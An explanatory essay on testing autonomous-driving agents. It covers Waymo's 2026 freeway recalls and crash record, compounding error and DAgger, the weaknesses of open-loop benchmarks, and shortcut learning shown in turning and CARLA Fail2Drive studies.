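NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company stopped freeway driving on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June it installed software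 that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

In early November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions, CBS News reported. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One was another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it had no remedy ready, and the other was over police officers directing traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488,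 the whole driverless fleet.

Part of the explanation may be that freeways were new to the fleet. Waymo started driverless service on California's freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Its large total mileage, which included years of city driving, was therefore little evidence of how its cars would handle freeway construction zones. In DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recall, the writer Vincent argues that roadworks and standing water must already have been in the training systems of a company like Waymo. On this account, the failures came from new combinations of familiar things, such as a closure combined with high speed, dense traffic and temporary signs. This is plausible, but Waymo's filing does not give enough detail to confirm it.

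The objection also assumes that a fleet masters a condition once it has met it. Stopped school buses are a counterexample, even though they are a common sight. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past, and by mid-November 2025 the company knew of 12 traffic citations for it. Waymo updated the software in every affected car to fix this between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

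Retraining can also make driving agents less safe in some scenarios while making them safer in others. DoNews reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan found this and call it a seesaw effect. If it is common, fleet operators can't assume that their vehicles still handle the conditions they handled before, and have to retest those conditions after every update.

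The recalls show that a fleet that had driven more than 200 million miles still failed repeatedly in conditions any driver would expect to meet. The failure rate can't be calculated from the filing on construction zones, which lists 13 cars that entered them in April and May but not how many zones Waymo's cars handled correctly. If the cars encountered 100 zones in all, the rate was 13%, and if they encountered 10,000, it was 0.13%. The filings also don't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who drive into floods and closed lanes too.

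### Waymo's crash record

Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 predicted from the human rate. Three is a small count, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 9, less than a sixth of the human figure. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

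The evidence is much weaker for a single city where the cars have driven few miles. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so zero proves little. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, the cars had no such crashes in 67.1 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15.

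Waymo itself compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the list of reports so that others can check the result. The human rates come from police reports, adjusted for where in each city Waymo's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate because drivers don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, which, if anything, understates its advantage.

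Outside analyses broadly agree with Waymo. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the fleet there had also grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars without using mileage, so it can't confirm that Waymo crashes less often. But the mix fits Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most.

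The fleet-mileage objection is therefore largely right for the roads and conditions in which Waymo's cars already drive. The crash record comes from real use, so it includes the unfamiliar situations the cars met there, which evidently caused few serious crashes. The record is much better evidence of safety on those roads than any benchmark score.

The same record doesn't show whether the cars are safe in other conditions. The human rates exclude freeways, so the 95% doesn't apply to the roads from which California banned the cars. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record also measures the agent together with Waymo's decisions about when and where to send it. If Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, their low crash rate is partly due to that caution and doesn't show that the agent can handle floods.

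A crash count also leaves out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a collision. Waymo told The Straits Times that its cars caused no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events that led to its November recall. These events therefore don't count toward the crash rate, even though the cars were driving where road workers could have been standing.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge from mileage because they are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would have to drive between 214 and 273 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the American rate. A single death would raise that to about 340 to 430 million miles. The software would have to stay similar enough over all those miles to count as the same driver.

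## Recorded drives and the errors a car makes for itself

Few research groups have a fleet on the road, so most train and judge agents on recorded drives. A recording contains only the situations its driver got into. An agent can copy such drives well and still fail when it drives by itself, even on a road it trained on, because its own small errors take the car to positions and headings the recordings don't contain.

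### How small errors grow

An agent that drives at 10 metres per second with its heading one degree off is half a metre from the human drivers' path after three seconds. If the training data contain few images from that position, the agent is more likely to choose a wrong action. That takes the car further from the path and makes another error even more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

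Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an upper limit on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive. Let ε be the average probability that the agent chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every step the car spends off the road. The expected total cost J then satisfies

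J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The limit contains T squared because a single error can spoil the rest of the drive. In the worst case, all of the agent's errors fall on the first step, where it goes wrong with probability Tε. If it never recovers, it is penalized on all T steps, which gives Tε × T = T²ε.

An agent that decides ten times a second and departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions could lose up to 4 steps on average in a 20-second drive of 200 steps. In a 100-second drive of 1,000 steps, it could lose up to 100, because a drive five times as long raises the limit 25-fold.

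The limit is pessimistic because it holds whatever the agent does after its first error. An agent that steers back to the middle of the lane does far better, but a test on recorded drives measures only ε, not this ability to recover.

### Training on the agent's own states

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger:

1. The expert drives, and the agent learns to copy the recorded actions.
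2. The agent drives, and the expert labels each situation the agent reaches with the action the expert would take there.
3. The developer adds these examples to the earlier data, retrains the agent on everything and goes back to step 2.

An agent with a low error in the situations it reaches by its own driving has a better limit:

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the agent's error in the situations its own driving leads to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can correct the car's course within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. With u = 5, the agent in the example could lose 0.1 steps in 20 seconds and 0.5 steps in 100 seconds. But if one wrong action can put the car in a ditch, u may be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again.

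DAgger's guarantee also requires many rounds of driving and labelling, a strongly convex loss function, and an agent that can copy the expert in all the situations collected. Deep networks don't meet the convexity condition, so the theorem gives a reason to expect improvement in today's agents but doesn't guarantee it.

Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human player demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear model learned to steer from the game images. Training the model on more of the player's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The track was the same in training and testing, so an unfamiliar road did not cause the falls.

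### Early evidence against open-loop scores

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether an agent's error on recorded drives predicts how well it drives. They trained many networks with different architectures and training data to steer in CARLA, then compared each network's steering error on recordings with its success in closed-loop drives. Error and success were only weakly related, and some networks with the same average error drove very differently.

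One reason is that an average doesn't reflect the order or direction of errors. An agent that steers one degree too far left at every step has the same mean squared error as one that alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right. The first agent leaves the road, while the second wobbles slightly around the right path.

Later studies found that agents could score well on recordings without using their cameras. These studies used nuScenes, then the usual open-loop test for end-to-end agents, which contains about 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared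 with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based agent. VAD had the lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819.

The command helped the small network somewhat because it was derived from what the human driver did next in the recording. "Turn left" meant that the driver would move more than two metres to the left within three seconds. Without the command, the network's error was 0.35 metres, still slightly below VAD's. The network's creators called it an impractical toy that could not drive a real car.

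Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much VAD relied on the car's current motion, which they call ego status. When they blanked all its camera images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing the current motion is usually close to what the human driver did.

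An agent can therefore do well on recordings by continuing the car's current motion, because a human driver produced that motion. In a closed loop, the agent's own actions produce the motion, so if the car has started to drift, an agent that relies on this shortcut will keep drifting.

### Whether better data and metrics rescue open-loop tests

These studies can also be used to defend open-loop testing, since the fault may lie in the particular recordings and metrics. Codevilla and colleagues found that steering error predicted driving better when they measured it on images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble the view from a car that has turned too far, so the error on them gives some indication of whether the agent would steer back. They also tried other metrics, including one that adds up the signed steering errors over several steps, weighted by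 speed, before taking the absolute value, so that a steady bias counts more than a wobble. Their proposed metrics correlated with driving performance more than 60% better than mean squared error did.

Li and colleagues added a metric for how often a plan crosses the edge of the road. Plans from a network using only ego status did so in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD, a camera-based agent with the same collision rate. The older metrics had not shown this weakness.

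Each metric still covers only part of driving, and improving one can make another worse. UniAD has an optional step that moves its plan away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%. A car can also score better on the road-edge metric by standing still. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost where it was and crossed the edge less often.

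NAVSIM follows this advice further than nuScenes does. It checks for collisions and road edges, and its second version adds rendered views near the human driver's path. This makes it a fairer test of the defence. If better data and metrics are enough, agents that plan a manoeuvre well on NAVSIM should also be able to drive it.

### Turns that agents can plan but not drive

In November 2026, Gao and colleagues reported that leading end-to-end agents often fail at ordinary turns of about 90 degrees. Their benchmark, LaWanle, has 269 such turns from three closed-loop simulators: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. All three render camera views of real streets reconstructed from recordings, and a human driver made every turn in the original recording.

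An agent fails a turn if it causes a collision, leaves the road, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking doesn't count as a failure. Gao and colleagues leave out turns that end for reasons unrelated to turning, such as a collision caused by another vehicle.

For comparison, the same analysis uses the 2,406 scenes in NAVSIM's main test set in which the human driver turns by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. A plan succeeds if it covers at least half of that turn and passes the checks for collisions, road edges, driving direction and traffic lights. Four released agents succeeded in 86% to 95% of these scenes. In the closed-loop simulators, where the rules were more lenient, six released agents passed 36% of the turns on average. The four agents with a NAVSIM result also averaged 36% there, so the two additional agents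 do not explain the drop.

An agent has little to decide in NAVSIM's turns. In about half of these scenes, the car is already turning when the agent receives the images, and every agent continues the turn. At the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as one that turns. An agent called garage normally receives target points along its route. A version without them scored less than half a point lower on NAVSIM, but its pass rate on turns in the closed-loop simulators was 7 to 29 percentage points lower.

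In about nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle. The most common failure was leaving the road. On Odyssey, the agent garage passed 41% of the turns, but it and several other agents completed about nine in ten equally long stretches of straight road.

The human baseline is a replay of the recorded drive through the same turns. It passed all of them on AlpaSim, 89% on Odyssey and 88% on HUGSIM. The failures on HUGSIM were all collisions with vehicles the simulator had added, which a replay can't react to. In the failures on Odyssey, a corner of the car crossed the mapped edge of the road by less than 0.8 metres without touching anything. A replay also never has to correct its own errors. The baseline shows the turns are drivable, but a proper comparison would need people driving in the simulators, which Gao and colleagues plan for future work.

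### What goes wrong inside the junction

On HUGSIM, each agent drove every turn from eight slightly different starts. The standard start was 25 metres before the junction. Six others each changed one thing at that point, moving the car half a metre to either side, rotating it three degrees either way, or changing its speed by one metre per second up or down. The eighth was 40 metres before the junction. Most agents had mixed results on 23% to 41% of turns, passing from some starts and failing from others.

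The agents had mostly corrected the differences in heading and speed before the junction. Ten metres before it, four in five starts were within two degrees of the heading of the successful drives, but two in five of these still failed. Inside the junction, the heading error shrank in the successful drives and grew in the failed ones.

Gao and colleagues then changed the car's heading at the junction entry, on turns that an agent otherwise passed. A rotation of four degrees towards the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and their own agent fail 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 after a rotation towards the outside. None of the three agents failed when the car was rotated in the opposite direction to the one that caused its failures. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres caused 1 failure in 176 runs. This does not show that position is unimportant, because a four-degree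 heading error soon moves the car much more than five centimetres sideways.

They also tried the reverse on failed turns, rotating each plan by the car's heading error relative to the human driver's path before the controller carried it out. These corrections, typically less than two degrees, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. The correction uses the human path, which an agent doesn't have on a real road, so it explains the failures but can't be used to fix them.

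These results only partly support the usual account of compounding error. When garage planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, 2% to 3% of its plans were wrong, compared with 12% from positions it had reached on its own. But in failed turns, the car was typically within about half a metre of the human path at the first wrong plan, closer than cars usually were in successful turns. A state can therefore be unfamiliar enough to cause errors even when the car is almost where a human driver would be.

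### Turn commands that some agents ignore

Two agents failed partly because they had learned from recorded turns to ignore the command to turn. WA-JEPA hardly changed its plan at a T-junction when Gao and colleagues switched the command from left to right. In 78% of the turns in its NAVSIM training data, the car's past motion revealed the turn, so the agent could usually copy the driver without using the command. In a closed loop, it tended to drive straight wherever the road allowed.

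DrivoR followed the command only at low speed. Human drivers slow down before a turn, so DrivoR's recorded examples of turning were mostly slow. In the HUGSIM runs where it missed the turn, it typically reached the junction at 8.6 metres per second. Gao and colleagues gave DrivoR a false speed reading of two metres per second on 110 of these missed turns. It then turned on 63 of them and passed 33, although the car was going faster than the reading. The junctions looked the same, so the speed reading alone had kept DrivoR from turning on those 63.

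### Differences between the simulators

Agents did best on the simulator that their developers had used. The table gives the percentage of turns each agent passed, with bold type for simulators on which its developers trained it or reported results. Gao and colleagues built one of the agents from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose original network keeps a car in its lane.

| Agent | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
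|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | **54** |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | **68** |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | **66** | 28 | 42 |
| garage | **54** | 41 | 51 |
| Retrained openpilot | **76** | 56 | 47 |
| Replayed human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The five agents with a home simulator passed 64% of the turns there and 36% on the other two simulators, though for garage the difference could be due to chance. UniAD had no home simulator but passed 57% on HUGSIM, slightly more than DrivoR, which had one.

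The home advantage may not come from memorised scenes. WA-JEPA and DrivoR had not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, and garage had not trained on AlpaSim's, but their developers may have chosen the version of each agent that scored best in that simulator. The simulators also differ in their cameras, route instructions and the controller that turns a plan into steering. Whether a plan succeeds can depend on the controller. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their agent completed only 6 of 12 turns it had driven cleanly before.

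The overall score from a single simulator can also hide poor turning. WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46 out of 1 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns and garage 51%. HUGSIM adds vehicles to most of its scenarios, and the score depends largely on how the agent reacts to them. The turns come from only 22 places, so small differences between agents on turns mean little.

### Retraining on the agent's own driving

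Gao and colleagues retrained openpilot's driving model to see whether an agent could learn to turn. They left its vision network unchanged and trained 5% of the parameters. The original model passed 19% of AlpaSim's turns. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%. They then used DAgger, in which the agent drove in AlpaSim scenes outside the test and a program with access to the map labelled each state with a path back to the correct lane. This raised the pass rate to 76%.

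The improvement carried over to the other simulators, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Most of Odyssey's scenes overlap with drives used in training, so HUGSIM is the better test of transfer. Gao and colleagues found that agents trained on the overlapping drives did not do measurably better on those scenes than agents trained on other drives, but their comparison could only have detected a large difference.

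DAgger accounts for only part of the gain. When Gao and colleagues left out the examples labelled from the agent's own states, the share of turns the agent passed fell by 9 percentage points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM. The closed-loop stage also included more training steps and a penalty for plans that left the road, which may explain some of the rest.

Pushing the car off course to create training examples was less useful. Gao and colleagues gave the car small pushes near junctions, labelled the path back and trained the agent further on these examples. The agent then recovered on 23 of 27 turns with such a push, compared with 14 for an agent trained equally long without the new examples. But it did not improve on turns without a push, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower than the comparison agent's. It had learned to rely more on the route it was given,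 and on Odyssey that route often lies outside the correct lane at corners.

### What a test in a new town leaves out

An agent can fail on roads much like those in its training data because its own driving takes the car into unfamiliar states. AutoVLA, DrivoR and WA-JEPA all trained on NAVSIM's nuPlan recordings. Odyssey's streets also come from nuPlan, though from different drives, and the three agents passed only 13% to 38% of its turns. Differences in cameras and control may explain some of the failures, but agents can fail this often without being in an unfamiliar kind of town.

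If one of these agents fails two-thirds of its turns in a new town, it may fail just as many in a familiar one. The tester needs a closed-loop result from a familiar town to tell whether the new streets caused the failures. Equal scores wouldn't show that the agent drives well, since it may be equally bad at correcting its errors in both towns.

A fuller test would change the car's state as well as the town, starting each turn from several positions, headings and speeds. Adding random noise to the controls, as Canevaro and colleagues do in *Shift & Drift*, can also put the car in unfamiliar states. With either method, the test still needs to let the agent drive long enough to make its own errors, because the agent that had practised recovering from pushes turned no better when nobody pushed it.

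## Test scenes that repeat the training scenes

CARLA's main benchmarks reuse the scenario types, objects and layouts of the training data, so even in a closed-loop test, an agent can score well by repeating what it learned to do in training.

### How CARLA's benchmarks came to reuse scenarios

CARLA's first leaderboard had only a few simple scenarios. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out in *PlanT 2.0* that it did not penalize slow driving and that agents could ignore stop signs. Leaderboard 2.0, released in 2023, requires higher speeds and has harder scenarios, such as a construction site that blocks the agent's lane while traffic approaches in the other lane.

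The new leaderboard had no public expert to demonstrate such manoeuvres until 2024, when PDM-Lite, which can solve all the scenarios, became available. Research groups now train agents on an expert's drives through these scenarios and test the agents on other routes with the same scenarios.

A new route still repeats parts of the training scenes, because each CARLA scenario is a script that places a small set of objects in a largely fixed arrangement. The standard parked car, for instance, is always in the same position in its lane. The street around a construction site may differ between training and testing, but the warning sign and the cones look the same.

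### Learning to react to the cones

In CARLA's construction scenario, a warning sign and traffic cones stand in the ego lane, and PDM-Lite changes lanes to pass them. An agent could learn from this to change lanes either when something blocks its way or when it detects cones. The table compares these two rules in a simplified world where construction sites are the only obstacles.

| Scene | In the training data? | "Avoid a blocked lane" | "Avoid cones" |
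|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, ego lane blocked | Yes | Change lanes | Change lanes |
| No cones, ego lane clear | Yes | Stay | Stay |
| Cones, but ego lane clear | No | Stay | Change lanes |
| No cones, but ego lane blocked | No | Change lanes | Stay |

Both rules match the expert perfectly on the training data, so those data do not favour the right one. Both also get a perfect score on a benchmark with only the first two kinds of scene. An agent that follows the cone rule is an example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a cue that predicts the right action in the training scenes but is not the reason the action is right. A tester needs scenes like those in the last two rows to detect shortcut learning.

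### Changing what PlanT 2.0 receives

PlanT 2.0 receives a box for each object instead of camera images, so an experimenter can move or delete an object by editing a few numbers. Its training data contained about 500,000 samples of PDM-Lite's driving, and the only static objects in its input came from construction sites. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited individual scenes and examined the path and speed the agent planned.

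When a construction site was moved from the agent's lane to the opposite lane, the agent still planned to swerve, as if the site were in front of it. It also swerved for a site beside the road. When the cones were removed but the large warning sign was left standing in the lane, the agent planned to drive straight on. We would expect these results from an agent that has learned to swerve whenever it sees cones.

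The experimenters also started the car closer to the site. From a moderate distance, the agent planned a path that cleared the obstacle. From closer starts it needed a sharper lane change, but the path it planned was hardly any sharper and ran into the site. PDM-Lite changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so the recordings contain few sharp lane changes. The agent had apparently memorised the usual trajectory instead of learning to adapt it to the available space.

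The agent also relied on the car's own heading as a shortcut. In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the car's lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. The agent correctly planned to wait when the car pointed straight ahead, but when the experimenters rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to drive at normal speed. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the other lane is free, so a car at an angle nearly always has a clear road in the recordings. An agent with this shortcut may not stop overtaking when a car appears. The training data already included shifted and rotated starting positions, which weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

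PlanT 2.0 also learned to predict what CARLA's scripts would do next. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The agent slowed down before the parked car had moved, probably because no other scenario has the same arrangement of parked cars. But the moment the parked car pulls out depends on the ego vehicle's speed, and braking early delays it. The ego vehicle can then get closer to the parked car than it ever did in the training data. When it was less than six metres away, the agent planned to drive on at 36 km/h, just as the parked car was about to pull out.

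These experiments are open-loop, so they don't show whether such plans lead to crashes.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive to test agents in closed loop on scenes missing from CARLA's usual scenarios. It has 200 routes in CARLA's Town13, averaging 219 metres and grouped into 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and destination, but one has a standard CARLA scene and the other has one change. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road in the standard version and a deer crosses it in the changed one.

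The changes belong to 17 scenario classes in four categories:

| Category | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | Construction site in the opposite lane; crowd on the pavement; picture of a child on a bus stop |
| Visual, lateral | 3 | Unfamiliar obstacle in the lane; parked car at an odd angle; construction site with parts missing |
| Visual, longitudinal | 5 | Animal crossing; stickers on a stop sign; car ahead braking without brake lights |
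| Behaviour | 4 | Road blocked completely; pedestrians walking along the lane |

In the robustness scenes, the agent should drive on as usual. In the lateral scenes it has to steer around something, and in the longitudinal scenes it has to slow down or stop. It practised both in training with other objects. The behaviour scenes require actions that the usual demonstrations rarely or never contain.

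The generalisation gap is the relative change from the familiar score to the changed score:

gap = 100 × (changed score − familiar score) / familiar score

TransFuser++ succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the changed ones. Its success rate therefore fell by 17.4 points, or 22.2%. Fail2Drive also combines the Driving Score (DS) and Success Rate (SR) into their harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

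The harmonic mean of the two scores for TransFuser++ on the changed routes is 2 × 75.4 × 61.1 / (75.4 + 61.1), or 67.5. The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower score, so a high Driving Score can't make up for many failed routes.

Failing a route is weak evidence against an agent if nobody could have completed it. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore added rules for the new scenarios to PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, and had it drive every route. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so nearly all the changed scenes are solvable. However, PDM-Lite receives the true positions of objects, so its success doesn't prove that a camera would show enough to drive safely. The small difference between its success rates is also no evidence that rule-based programs generalise well, because its developers wrote rules for these scenes.

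### How much seven agents lost

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned agents and averaged three runs of each. The table lists the results, with the extended expert in the last row.

| Agent | Input | SR, familiar (%) | SR, changed (%) | HM, familiar | HM, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 41.2 | 33.9 |
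| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera, lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| Extended PDM-Lite | True object positions | 97.0 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 94.6 |

On average, the learned agents' success rate fell by 22.8% (15 percentage points) and their harmonic mean by 16.3%. PlanT 2.0 had the best score on familiar scenes but the largest drop, 25.0% on the harmonic mean. It receives the true position of every object, so poor vision can't explain its failures.

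A small gap can also mean that the agent already did poorly on the familiar routes. Orion's harmonic mean fell by only 7.7%, but Orion failed nearly half of the familiar routes. UniAD's score in the lateral category rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13, so it was very low in both versions. The gap is easier to interpret for the four agents that scored above 70 on the familiar routes. The next table gives their harmonic means on the changed routes, with the relative change in brackets.

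| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Visual, lateral | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| Behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |

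The agents coped fairly well when they only had to brake for something new. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD drew its pedestrian box around an animal's legs. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, presumably because only emergency vehicles take the agent's right of way in CARLA's standard scenarios.

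Some of the lost points don't reflect dangerous driving. When stickers or snow covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

The closed-loop results confirmed the cone shortcut. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing and only the large warning sign was left. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. Two agents can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same type of scene, and a test that removes only the cones would miss the one TransFuser++ learned. PlanT 2.0 also made a full evasive manoeuvre for a mailbox on the centre line, even though the mailbox wasn't in its way.

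### Unfamiliar obstacles, blocked roads and pedestrians

All four of the stronger agents did very badly when an unfamiliar obstacle was in their lane. TransFuser++ had a harmonic mean of 22.8, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. The obstacles were large and clearly visible. In one example, the obstacle is clear in the lidar data, but TransFuser++ detected no object there. Many of the obstacles come from the same collection of 3D models as CARLA's standard objects, so unusual textures are unlikely to be the main cause. The agents seem to have learned to avoid certain objects rather than anything in their lane.

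In another scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the agent has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. TransFuser++ sometimes failed even after detecting the obstacle. In one case, it correctly marked a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. The standard scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the agents had no demonstrations of stopping and waiting for one to clear. A benchmark can score this fallback behaviour separately.

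SimLingo had the most trouble with pedestrians walking along the lane. Its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of its drives. It slowed down at first but ran into the pedestrians when they paused. The scene descriptions it produces along with its driving plan often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Its learned ability to follow vehicles didn't carry over to pedestrians.

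The gaps in these last two scenarios are harder to interpret than the gap between a pedestrian and a deer. The familiar version of the blocked road is the same road with nothing on it, where the agent only has to keep driving. A fall from nearly 100 to a low score shows that the agent can't handle the blocked road, but this comparison alone can't show whether it fails because the scene is unfamiliar or because it is harder than an empty road. The expert's success suggests that waiting is easy for a program with a rule for it. To separate these causes, a tester could train the same agent with demonstrations of blocked roads and measure how much the gap shrinks.

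*RoG-DAgger* (2026) gives SimLingo further training guided by its own driving. This raised its harmonic mean on the changed behaviour routes from 31.2 to 62.0, so a large part of the original failure was due to training. But its score on the changed robustness routes fell from 86.8 to 80.7.

### Whether the painted wall is a fair test

In Fail2Drive's most extreme scenario, a wall stands across the road, and in four of five cases the wall has a full-size photograph of a road on it. The four stronger agents all scored nearly 100 on the empty road and 0 with the wall in place. SimLingo planned to follow the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in the photograph.

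One could object that such walls don't exist on real roads and might fool a human driver too. SimLingo has a single front camera, and one image of a good photograph may contain too little information to tell it from a road. The difference shows as the car moves, because a flat picture grows evenly while objects on a real road shift relative to each other, but an agent that hardly uses earlier images can't benefit from this. For a camera-only agent, the wall is closer to a deliberate deception than to a test of ordinary driving.

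The objection doesn't apply to the other failures. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, and still drove into it. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, so a photograph can't affect it. The agents also failed at the plain brick wall. SimLingo detected one such wall but tried to change lanes around it, although it blocked the whole road. The wall is therefore a fair test of whether an agent with suitable sensors stops for a solid object, but it shouldn't count as evidence of how often agents would crash in real traffic.

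Most of the overall gap remains when the wall is excluded. Judging from the count of four in five, the wall appears to account for five of the 100 pairs. Without them, TransFuser++'s success rate would fall from about 77% to 64%, a relative drop of 17% instead of 22%.

### Whether familiar scores still rank agents correctly

Despite all these failures, tests in familiar scenes could still help a developer choose between agents, because the developer only needs to know how they rank. If every agent's score drops by about the same amount in unfamiliar scenes, the agent that scores best in familiar scenes will also score best in unfamiliar ones.

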